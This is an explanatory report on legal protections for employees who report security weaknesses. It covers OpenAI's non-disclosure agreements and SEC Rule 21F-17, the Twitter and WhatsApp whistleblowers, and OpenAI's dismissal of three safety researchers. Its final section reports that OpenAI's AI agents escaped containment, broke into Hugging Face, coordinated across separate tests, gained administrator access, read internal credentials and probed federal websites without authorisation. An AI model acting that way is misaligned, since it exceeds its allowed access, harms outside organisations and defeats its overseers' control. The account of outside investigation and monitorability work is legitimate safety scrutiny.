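On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported the seven-page letter on 13 July. The letter referred to a formal complaint that the whistleblowers had already filed. That complaint remains confidential, so the public cannot check the letter's allegations against all the contracts that the whistleblowers gave to the SEC.

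Their law firm set out four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

The non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for telling the SEC about violations of securities law. An employee who read them literally might have concluded that telling the SEC that OpenAI had misled investors would be a breach. OpenAI told the Post that it had already made important changes to its exit process to remove non-disparagement terms, according to heise's *OpenAI: Whistleblowers seek contract audit by stock authority*. Those changes addressed future departures, but people who had left earlier might have kept quiet for years because of the old wording.

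The whistleblowers said staff needed the company's permission to give confidential information to federal authorities. This may be the most damaging of the four terms for someone reporting a security weakness, because they would have to tell the company who they were and what they planned to report, and the company could refuse.

OpenAI answered this point more directly in a letter to a group of senators on 31 July. According to Warren and Trahan, it wrote that its employee handbook "makes clear" that staff may report to any government agency, and that it forbids retaliation. Warren and Trahan asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment contract. The answer matters because a company that sued a former employee would probably rely on the contract. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many requests for permission to disclose information OpenAI had received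 from staff since 2023, and whether it had granted each one. Even a few requests would show that staff took the requirement seriously.

The contracts allegedly required staff to keep secret the agreements that broke securities law. Piper had found a similar term in the exit agreement. An employee bound by such a term could not safely show the contract to a regulator, who would need to read it to decide whether it was legal.

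The SEC pays people whose information leads to successful enforcement, and OpenAI allegedly made staff waive their right to that money. An award is 10 to 30 per cent of what the authorities collect in cases with at least $1 million in sanctions, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*. An employee who signed the waiver could still report a violation, but with less hope of compensation if doing so ruined their career. OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the allegations about awards and secret agreements.

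The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper one and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. They argued that OpenAI's reforms should not end the matter, citing as their main precedent KBR, an engineering company that paid a $130,000 penalty even though it had agreed to correct its confidentiality statement. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, this was the first SEC action of its kind. A fine that size would make little difference to OpenAI, which was valued at about $80 billion in May 2024. An order to notify everyone who had signed the agreements would probably do more good, since some former employees may still believe that the old terms bind them.

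OpenAI told the senators that it had voided the non-disparagement clauses of all current and former employees, and had written to those employees again in July. This release is broader than the one it announced in May, which excluded mutual clauses. The company may have extended the release, or Warren and Trahan may have left the exception out of their summary.

### Rule 21F-17

The complaint rests on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. That includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to do so. The rule makes an exception for certain information connected with legal representation, so a company's lawyers cannot freely pass on what their client has told them. If an employee contacts the SEC, the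 rule also lets SEC staff talk to that employee without the consent of the company's lawyers, as FindLaw's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* shows.

For an employee with an NDA, Rule 21F-17 is in one respect stronger than the trade secret immunity. The immunity leaves the company free to sue for breach of contract, but under the rule the company breaks the law if it uses the contract to block a report to the SEC. The Dodd-Frank Act separately prohibits retaliation against people who give the SEC information about possible securities violations, according to the SEC (2011). An employee who qualifies for both protections can use them to contest a lawsuit or a dismissal.

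In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, written after seven more companies had settled with the SEC, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop called the rule "outrageously broad" because it applies to any action by anyone that impedes a whistleblower. A company that settles does not ask a court to decide how far the rule can reach, so OpenAI could have raised that question if the SEC had brought a case against it. But a court could narrow the rule considerably without making it legal for a contract to require staff to ask permission before they speak to the regulator, because such a requirement is close to the centre of what the rule forbids.

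### Why a security weakness may fall outside the rule

Rule 21F-17 covers communication with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. It does not protect reports to the FBI, CISA or an outside evaluator. It also does not cover reports of a weakness unrelated to what a company tells its investors, however dangerous the weakness is.

The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto says the SEC's whistleblower programme may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice of a securities sale exempt from full registration. The firm lists two kinds of report that might involve security: evidence that a company's public statements do not match its internal practice, and failure to tell investors about major risks. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in describing the programme generously, but both categories are plausible grounds for a securities case.

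The same shared password could therefore be inside or outside the rule, depending on what the company has told its investors.

| What the engineer knows | Would the rule cover a report to the SEC? |
|---|---|
| The company told investors that only a few named people could open the weight store | Probably |
| A thief used the password, and the company hid the theft while raising money | Probably |
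| The company told investors only that it takes security seriously | Uncertain |
| The company accurately described the weakness to investors | Probably not |
| The engineer has no idea what investors were told | Uncertain |

The rule covers "possible" violations, so the engineer does not have to prove fraud, but may need a lawyer to work out whether there is a securities issue. But the SEC's job is to protect investors. It could punish a company for a misleading statement about the password without having the expertise to check that the weight store was now secure.

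The rule could cover more weaknesses if AI companies go ahead with plans to sell shares to the public. OpenAI confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic did (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). A public company must describe its main risks in far more detail than a private one, and staff can compare each statement about security with what they see at work. But a company can reduce this exposure by describing its risks in general terms.

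### What came of the complaint

The SEC does not appear to have announced any charge, settlement or fine against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency usually investigates in private and may close a case without saying so, so its silence does not show that it rejected the complaint. It may have investigated and found too little, decided that OpenAI's changes were enough, or never opened a case. Neither OpenAI nor the SEC immediately responded when the Associated Press asked about the complaint in July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

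The whistleblowers argued in their letter that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the SEC to act, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the same month Gensler left the agency. Rule 21F-17 does not depend on that order, and it was still in effect in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. A future SEC could still use it against an AI company whose contracts had similar terms.

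## Security managers at Twitter and WhatsApp who went to regulators

Peiter Zatko ran security at Twitter, and Attaullah Baig managed security work at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Both told federal agencies that their employers protected users' data poorly, and both lost their jobs. Unlike Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, they were security staff in the strict sense. But they worked on social media and messaging rather than AI, and the weaknesses they described put user accounts at risk rather than model weights.

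Poor security is often legal, so Zatko and Baig both argued that security at their companies contradicted what the companies had promised a regulator or told investors. Zatko testified to the Senate about two months after filing his complaint. Baig has had less success. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed his lawsuit over the loss of his job, though he was free to try again.

### Zatko's complaint about Twitter

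Zatko, a hacker widely known as Mudge, had held senior roles at Google, the payments company Stripe and the Defense Department, according to *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*, a CNN report that the Oregon television station KTVZ republished. Twitter hired him in November 2020, a few months after attackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other famous users to promote a Bitcoin scam. It fired him in January 2022.

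That July he filed complaints with the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. Schweller (2022), in *Former Twitter Security Chief Files Whistleblower Disclosure Alleging Egregious Deficiencies*, reported that Zatko accused the company of deceiving regulators, investors and its own board. His main allegations about security were that:

- about half of Twitter's roughly 500,000 servers ran outdated software;
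- about half of its roughly 7,000 employees had access to sensitive internal systems;
- more than 30 per cent of staff computers had automatic updates switched off;
- about once a week, Twitter had a security incident serious enough to report to a government agency.

The broad access resembles what William Saunders later described at OpenAI, where he said hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. In both cases, an attacker would have needed to recruit or deceive only one of many people.

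Zatko also accused Twitter of breaking a 2011 settlement with the FTC. The settlement barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about how well it protected their private information, according to The Trusted Professional's *Twitter’s Former Security Chief Files Whistleblower Complaint*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that Twitter had to maintain a comprehensive security programme for ten years and have an independent auditor assess it every other year. An outdated server might not break any law by itself, but at Twitter it could be evidence that the company had lied to the FTC about its programme. In May 2022, Twitter had already agreed to pay $150 million over a separate allegation that it breached the settlement by using phone numbers collected for security to target advertising.

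Congressional committees also received the complaint, and it soon leaked. In its first report, published in August and carried by KTVZ, CNN said a senior Democratic aide on Capitol Hill had given it a copy of the document, which ran to about 200 pages with exhibits. Publicity probably helped Zatko, but anyone who sends Congress details of an unpatched flaw cannot control who reads them next. The committees had received a redacted version. An engineer could take the same precaution by giving legislators a general description of the weakness and sending the technical details only to an agency able to protect them.

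### Twitter's reply

Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance. In a statement quoted by CNN (2022), it called his account a false narrative "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" and said security and privacy had long been company-wide priorities. CNN's first report also included the criticism that Zatko at times did not understand Twitter's obligations to the FTC.

Twitter called Zatko's timing opportunistic. In July 2022 Elon Musk was trying to abandon his agreement to buy Twitter, and evidence that the company had misled investors was useful to him. Zatko's lawyer said Zatko had begun the process before Musk became involved and had not been in contact with him. Zatko's motives have little bearing on whether half the servers were out of date. Twitter could have answered that claim with an inventory, but its quoted statement contained no figures.

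As head of security, Zatko was responsible for many of the problems he described, and Twitter could reasonably ask why he had not fixed more of them in 14 months. He also had an interest in blaming the executives above him. But a head of security needs money and cooperation from the rest of the company, and the problems had built up over many years before he arrived.

### The settlement and the Senate hearing

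In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had agreed in June to pay Zatko about $7 million to settle a dispute over compensation he lost when the company dismissed him. The parties completed the deal shortly before he filed his complaint. A confidentiality agreement in the deal barred him from speaking publicly about his time at Twitter or disparaging the company. According to the newspaper, it allowed whistleblower complaints to the government and testimony to Congress.

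Those exceptions allowed Zatko to testify under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September. He said that Twitter did not know what data it held or where it kept it, and so could not protect it. He also said that the FBI had warned the company that at least one Chinese agent was on its payroll. He might have broken the agreement if he had made the same remarks in a newspaper interview.

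The SEC's Rule 21F-17 already barred Twitter from using a contract to block reports to the SEC. Twitter's exception for testimony to Congress went further than that rule, which does not mention Congress. The agreement shows that a company can protect its secrets from the press and competitors without requiring staff to get permission before they contact the government, a requirement that OpenAI's contracts allegedly included. It would still have been little help to someone who wanted to consult an outside evaluator.

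Few engineers could expect a similar deal. Zatko was a famous executive with a large claim for lost pay, so he had reason to hire good lawyers and Twitter had reason to settle. He had also left before he spoke to Congress, so Twitter could no longer dismiss him for it. Current employees face more risk. In 2026 Grassley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about a letter alleging that Meta had recently dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with the senator's office and the Judiciary Committee. Grassley did not say what jobs they had held, and the allegation remains unproved.

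### Baig's reports at WhatsApp

Baig reported problems internally at Meta for years before he went to a regulator, according to his lawsuit as described in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

| Date | Event, according to Baig |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Soon after joining WhatsApp, he discovered "systemic cybersecurity failures" |
| January 2024 | He wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel, alleging violations of SEC rules and a 2020 FTC order |
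| November 2024 | He filed a form with the SEC about the weaknesses and Meta's failure to tell investors about them |
| December 2024 | He told Zuckerberg about the SEC filing |
| January 2025 | He told Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department |
| February 2025 | Meta dismissed him |
| September 2025 | He sued Meta |

He alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were taking over the accounts of 100,000 users a day. In his first letter to Zuckerberg, he also accused Meta's central security team of falsifying reports to hide decisions not to fix weaknesses that could allow data theft. If this was true, he could not safely take the problem to his managers, because some of the people responsible for acting on his reports were concealing the evidence.

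Like Zatko, Baig relied on a promise his company had already made to the FTC. Under the 2020 order, Meta, then called Facebook, paid a $5 billion penalty and agreed to strengthen its privacy protections. Baig also thought Meta had broken the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* lists the violations he believed he saw, including a failure to disclose material weaknesses in the company's internal controls over information security.

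Baig gave up the protection of secrecy when he told Zuckerberg by letter that he had gone to the SEC. But an employee who sues over retaliation generally has to show that the employer knew about the report, and the letter makes that hard for Meta to deny. He was dismissed less than two months later, which makes a connection plausible.

Meta denied any connection. Carl Woog, a WhatsApp spokesperson, said that Baig had been dismissed for poor performance and was making distorted claims about his former colleagues' work. Baig alleged that his managers had marked down his performance for two years because of his complaints. The poor reviews might show that Meta had concerns about his work long before he contacted the SEC, or that it began punishing him while he was still reporting internally. Reviews from before his first complaint would be better evidence, if they exist.

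Baig called himself WhatsApp's head of security, but another company spokesperson, Zade Alsawah, described him as a software engineering manager with several directors above him. Baig's lawyer sent Bloomberg a press release and emails in which Meta employees called Baig head of security. His rank might affect how much he knew about what Meta told investors, but it has little to do with whether 1,500 engineers could read user data.

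Alsawah also said that the Labor Department had dismissed Baig's retaliation complaint. Baig said in his lawsuit that the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, after which the law let him take the claim to federal court. Both statements could be accurate, because the dismissal may have been an initial finding, which an employee can contest, rather than a final decision.

### Why the judge dismissed the lawsuit

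The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids public companies from retaliating against staff who tell a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor about securities fraud, wire fraud, some other frauds or violations of SEC rules. Staff must reasonably believe that the misconduct took place, but they do not have to prove it.

On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Baig had not met this test. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains that he alleged too few facts to show that he had reported violations of SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules, or to support the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud. According to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, the judge also found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls.

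Beeler ruled only on whether Baig's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim under this one law. She did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta fired him. She dismissed the case without prejudice, so Baig could file a corrected version. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a later ruling, so it is uncertain whether the case is still active.

Baig had difficulty partly because the Act recognises only one of his two legal arguments. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes the lawsuit as about possible violations of the FTC order. An FTC order can give an employee a strong reason to contact the FTC, but breaking one is not on the Act's list of misconduct, and the FTC has no general anti-retaliation law of its own. A worker in California might do better under the state's Labor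 Code, which covers reports of any violation of law.

Baig was trained to recognise that too many engineers could read user data, and he was probably right to think that investors would want to know. But to keep his protection, he also had to connect that weakness to specific duties under securities law, which many lawyers would find hard. Keating, Cesaratto and Krezmien (2022), in *Twitter Whistleblower Claim Is Cautionary Tale For Employers*, advised companies to respond quickly and effectively when security staff raise repeated concerns. That is sensible advice, but a company that expects to win in court has less reason to follow it.

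### When a weakness makes a statement false

A case against the software company SolarWinds shows more precisely when poor security can mislead investors. In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software and used it to enter many customers' systems. The SEC later sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SolarWinds case in July 2024. Akin's *Cybersecurity After SolarWinds* (2024), a law firm's guide to the ruling, explains that alleged security failures could not support a claim about internal controls without a link to financial accounting. In the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, "internal accounting controls" are the systems that keep a company's financial records accurate, and a weak password does not make those records inaccurate. Baig faced the same limit two years later.

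The surviving claim concerned a Security Statement in which SolarWinds had presented itself as following the industry's best practices. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the SEC had adequately alleged that the company used poor passwords and gave staff far too much access. The judge thought this contradiction could have misled investors about something that mattered to them. The SEC dropped the remaining case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

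This distinction is reasonable. Every large company has unfixed weaknesses, and if each one made the company's general assurances fraudulent, any disagreement over the security budget could become a securities case. A company also cannot publish a list of its unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but it can avoid claiming that only a few people have access when hundreds do. An employee using this argument should therefore start by identifying the exact company statement that the weakness contradicts.

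The case also gives security managers a personal reason to speak up. When the judge allowed claims against Brown to continue, he cited Brown's own internal messages and presentations. A manager who stays silent about a public statement they know is false may share the blame for it. The same risk could lead some managers to stop putting their concerns in writing, which would leave them with less evidence if they later needed to report the problem.

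### Private AI companies and share offerings

An engineer at a private AI company can make fewer of these arguments. In the earlier example, a shared password opens a store of unreleased weights. If the company has no agreement with the FTC about its security, it has no order to break. The FTC can still act against a private company that deceives consumers, but the theft of unreleased weights might not affect any consumer's data. The agency would have a much clearer interest if the same password also opened users' conversations with a chatbot.

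An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the company's 2023 breach to the FTC, for example, would have struggled to name a broken promise to consumers, since the hacker apparently took no customer information. The SEC would have been a better choice only if OpenAI had told investors something that the breach contradicted.

Private companies can commit securities fraud when they sell shares, so their staff can still make the argument about investors, but their protection is narrower. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rule against retaliation mainly covers public companies, so an engineer at a private company who reports the password only to a manager could not rely on it. The Dodd-Frank Act may protect staff of private companies if they report a possible securities violation to the SEC itself. They can therefore have more legal protection if they go to the regulator first, even though a manager could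 change the password the same day.

A company's voluntary promises may partly fill the gap. Some AI developers publish policies on how they will protect their model weights, and an investor may rely on such a policy, as SolarWinds' investors might have relied on its Security Statement. A specific commitment, such as letting only named staff access the weights, would give the engineer something definite to cite.

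OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public, which would considerably expand their legal duties to disclose security risks and incidents. A company can face lawsuits if it misdescribes its material risks in its prospectus, the document it gives to prospective investors. Once listed, it must also explain each year how it manages cybersecurity risk. If it judges a security incident to be material, it normally has four business days to disclose it. The theft of a leading model's weights could easily be material, since the weights may be among the company's most valuable assets. A bad password that nobody has yet exploited probably would not require immediate disclosure, but it could make the annual description misleading.

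Staff would also gain the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including for reports to a supervisor. The Act's wording suggests that this protection begins only when the company's registration with the SEC takes effect. An engineer who reported a false statement about security in a draft prospectus would therefore do so before this protection began, when a correction would be most useful to investors. Even at a public company, as Baig found, an employee must show how the weakness relates to fraud or an SEC rule.

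Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and took it private. This removed most of its duties to public shareholders, but its obligations to the FTC remained.

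## OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers after the Hugging Face investigation

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a break-in by its own AI agents, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators OpenAI invited to examine it. OpenAI says all three broke its policies on sensitive information but has not said publicly what the information was. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations. Wang says it objected to her access to an executive's email.

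Zatko and Baig went to regulators without their employers' approval. Korbak spoke to evaluators his employer had invited. That should be about the safest way for an employee to discuss a serious failure with an outsider. None of the three dismissed researchers was a security engineer, and neither they nor OpenAI have publicly suggested that they revealed a way to steal model weights.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

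In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two outside organisations examine its internal records: METR, a non-profit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August.

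METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they asked how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI eventually gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its estimate.

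OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts that METR reviewed came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI ran its own inquiry, or its plans to prevent another attack. They also did not examine a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

That last exclusion matters most for security staff. In what appears to be the same episode, agents gained administrator access to internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that tracks OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general. An engineer who knew why those credentials were so easy to reach might have met METR's staff in the building but had no clear permission to tell them.

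OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators therefore learned much that the public did not, but they could still publish a long and unflattering account.

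### OpenAI's notices and Senator Blumenthal's questions

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

Some OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs much earlier. In May, a team saw agents from supposedly separate tests exchanging messages but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Better whistleblower protection would probably not have helped at that point, because the people who saw the signs do not seem to have thought they had anything serious to report.

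Over the following months, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity and notified organisations whose systems the agents had affected, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In late September, NPR had reported that OpenAI said its agents had probed federal websites without the company's knowledge. OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of the organisations it notified, or the dates, so the public cannot tell how long most of them waited to be told.

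Senator Richard Blumenthal suspected that OpenAI had more to disclose, and in a letter of 9 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) he asked Sam Altman to list every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off access to it. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites, and why it had not disclosed those incidents. He also asked when the company had told its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees such decisions, about the breaches. He gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer, though a letter from one senator does not legally compel a reply.

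Blumenthal based his request for a complete list of other incidents on an OpenAI employee's remark to Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark gave him a reason to ask, although it contained no technical detail that an attacker could use. His letter also cited a public post by Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI at the time, in a passage about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither side appears to have named that post as a reason for Korbak's dismissal.

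The senator also asked whether OpenAI had withheld information from METR and Redwood, citing a New York Times report that the company had allowed them data from only one week. METR's account partly supports this, since nearly all of its transcripts came from the last week of the agreed period. But METR also wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had supplied more data on request. This suggests that OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine much more than it obstructed their work.

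### Korbak and the talks with METR

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account of events in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two of OpenAI's advisory groups, then posted it publicly. Each also wrote on X about the reason OpenAI had given for the dismissal.

Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he studied monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing or planning, especially by reading the reasoning it writes out. During the Hugging Face investigation he was the technical point of contact for METR, so OpenAI relied on him to talk to outsiders about its own failure.

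*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Korbak's account of his dismissal. He said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. According to Korbak, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said it did not tell him which statements it meant or when he had made them, gave no other reason and put nothing in writing.

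In the letter, Korbak and colleagues added that he had made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies at the time. They argued that the investigation was particularly sensitive and that the outsiders would not have trusted OpenAI without close communication.

His role is strong evidence that he was allowed to speak to METR, but it does not show that he was allowed to tell METR everything. He might have discussed a subject outside the agreed scope or shared data before OpenAI approved it. He might equally have only answered the investigators' questions, which increased as their visits continued. METR is the only outside party likely to know, and it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. Its refusal is hard to interpret because METR needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work and may have agreed to keep such conversations confidential.

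### Balesni and the work with other companies

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, before he joined OpenAI. He took part in the Hugging Face investigation too, but much of his contact with outsiders came from coordinating work among AI companies on commitments to keep their models monitorable.

He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he coordinated the project with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. In a post quoted by ABC News, he said he believed OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext and blamed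 the company's near-term corporate interests.

If board members and executives took part as he described, OpenAI must have emails or meeting records that would support him. But executives can favour a project without approving every document it produces. A company also has good reason to be stricter about talks involving its rivals than about talks with a non-profit evaluator, since companies negotiating limits on how they build models may have to reveal some of their plans. Aschenbrenner likewise said he had removed sensitive material before sending a document to outside researchers, and OpenAI still objected to what was left.

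The three also denied being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about the technique behind Astra. They said they did not know who the source was and that the article had damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly accused them of that leak.

### Wang and the executive's email

Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to train or use. She had previously led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term. OpenAI is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing, so her support for pacing probably does not explain her dismissal by itself.

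Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access to the executive's account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

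Wang's case therefore has no obvious connection with disclosure to outsiders, but it is the closest thing in the dispute to a report of a security weakness. An account that keeps access its user no longer needs is a common security lapse, and Wang says she reported it twice. If she is right, OpenAI dismissed her over a fault that its own IT department had not fixed.

Her requests to IT and her message to the executive should be easy to find, and the system's logs might show how many of the executive's emails she opened. One accident that she reported at once would be a very weak reason to dismiss anyone, but the company's decision would look much more reasonable if she opened several sensitive messages over a longer period.

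### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI added some detail to its position over about nine days. When The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, the company said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that, after the three published their letter, the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

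OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If that is accurate, the former employees' accounts are incomplete, since Korbak and Wang each described only one reason. It is unclear from the statement whether each of them committed several violations or OpenAI was counting the violations of all three together. The statement also seems to imply that some of the conduct involved the evaluator, although Forlini reported that OpenAI had not linked the dismissals to its communication with METR.

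OpenAI denied that it was punishing criticism. It gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had shared with staff on 7 October, the day before the three went public. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote, adding that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations to continue working with outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models and support open discussion with other safety organisations. OpenAI also said publicly that it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

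OpenAI has a serious argument that a company needs to trust its staff to respect the agreed limits when it gives evaluators access to confidential records. Without that trust, it may decide that the access is too risky to offer again. OpenAI's decision to invite METR's investigators back twice also counts in its favour, because a company that simply wanted to avoid scrutiny would hardly have done so.

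OpenAI also has ordinary reasons to say little in public. A detailed description of the mishandled information could reveal it again, and a specific accusation against a named person could lead to a lawsuit. But neither reason fully explains why the company would refuse to give Korbak details in private, since he already knew what he had told METR. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. No such letter appears to have become public.

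On the public evidence, OpenAI may well welcome outside evaluators while wanting tight control over what its staff tell them. This would fit both its denial that it punishes people for raising concerns and Korbak's account of his dismissal, but it would not explain Wang's dismissal.

### Rules written during the investigation

The letter's main complaint is that OpenAI's staff could not tell what was allowed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They argued that if people could lose their jobs for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI maintains that the policies were clear.

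Both descriptions could be true if they refer to different rules. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy against sharing confidential information but no settled policy on what its technical contact could tell METR. An employee in that position is allowed to share some confidential information, but it is hard to determine how much.

METR's account gives the complaint some support. The visit tripled in length, the set of transcripts grew, and OpenAI was still investigating the attack while METR was examining it. Someone at OpenAI must have had to decide at short notice what the visitors could see. It is plausible that the rules for staff were also changing, but METR did not describe those rules, so its account does not confirm this.

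The internal memo gives this view more support. In their third recommendation, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI's strong agreement with that request suggests it accepts that its guidance could be clearer. OpenAI could reply that a policy may need improvement and still plainly forbid what the three did. To judge that reply, an outsider would need to see the policy as it stood in August and the messages OpenAI objected to.

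OpenAI published guidance shortly before the dismissals, but it was for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had named four areas and seven principles. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, much as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. METR had published its report almost four weeks earlier, so these principles could not have guided Korbak during the investigation.

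The complaint fits Korbak best. Balesni's project with other companies was separate from the investigation, though the letter describes it as "similar territory", and he says he checked with his managers as he went. The complaint hardly applies to Wang, because nobody disputes that employees should stay out of an executive's email without permission. She says she had permission, tried to give it up and then made a mistake.

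Unclear rules also affect what punishment is fair. Immediate dismissal can be reasonable for deliberately leaking secrets, but it is harsh for misjudging a new and poorly explained limit. The three researchers described their dismissals as abrupt and mentioned no earlier warning. OpenAI had formally warned Aschenbrenner before dismissing him. If OpenAI did warn Korbak during the investigation that he was telling METR too much, his argument about unclear rules would be much weaker.

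### Fear among staff and evidence of silence

The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

This is evidence that the three feared a chilling effect, and it suggests that they had heard of fear among their former colleagues. It does not show that anyone has withheld a safety concern. They did not quote a current employee or give an example of a conversation that did not take place. They also had an interest in showing that their dismissals harmed other people too. But current staff who are frightened are unlikely to say so under their own names, so the lack of public testimony is only weak evidence that they are unafraid.

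Forlini noted that conversation and controversy seemed to continue among OpenAI's staff in the week after the dismissals. If so, staff had not been silenced altogether, but complaining to a colleague is much less risky than talking to METR. A better test would compare how often staff spoke to evaluators or raised safety concerns before and after October. OpenAI may have some of that information but does not appear to have published any.

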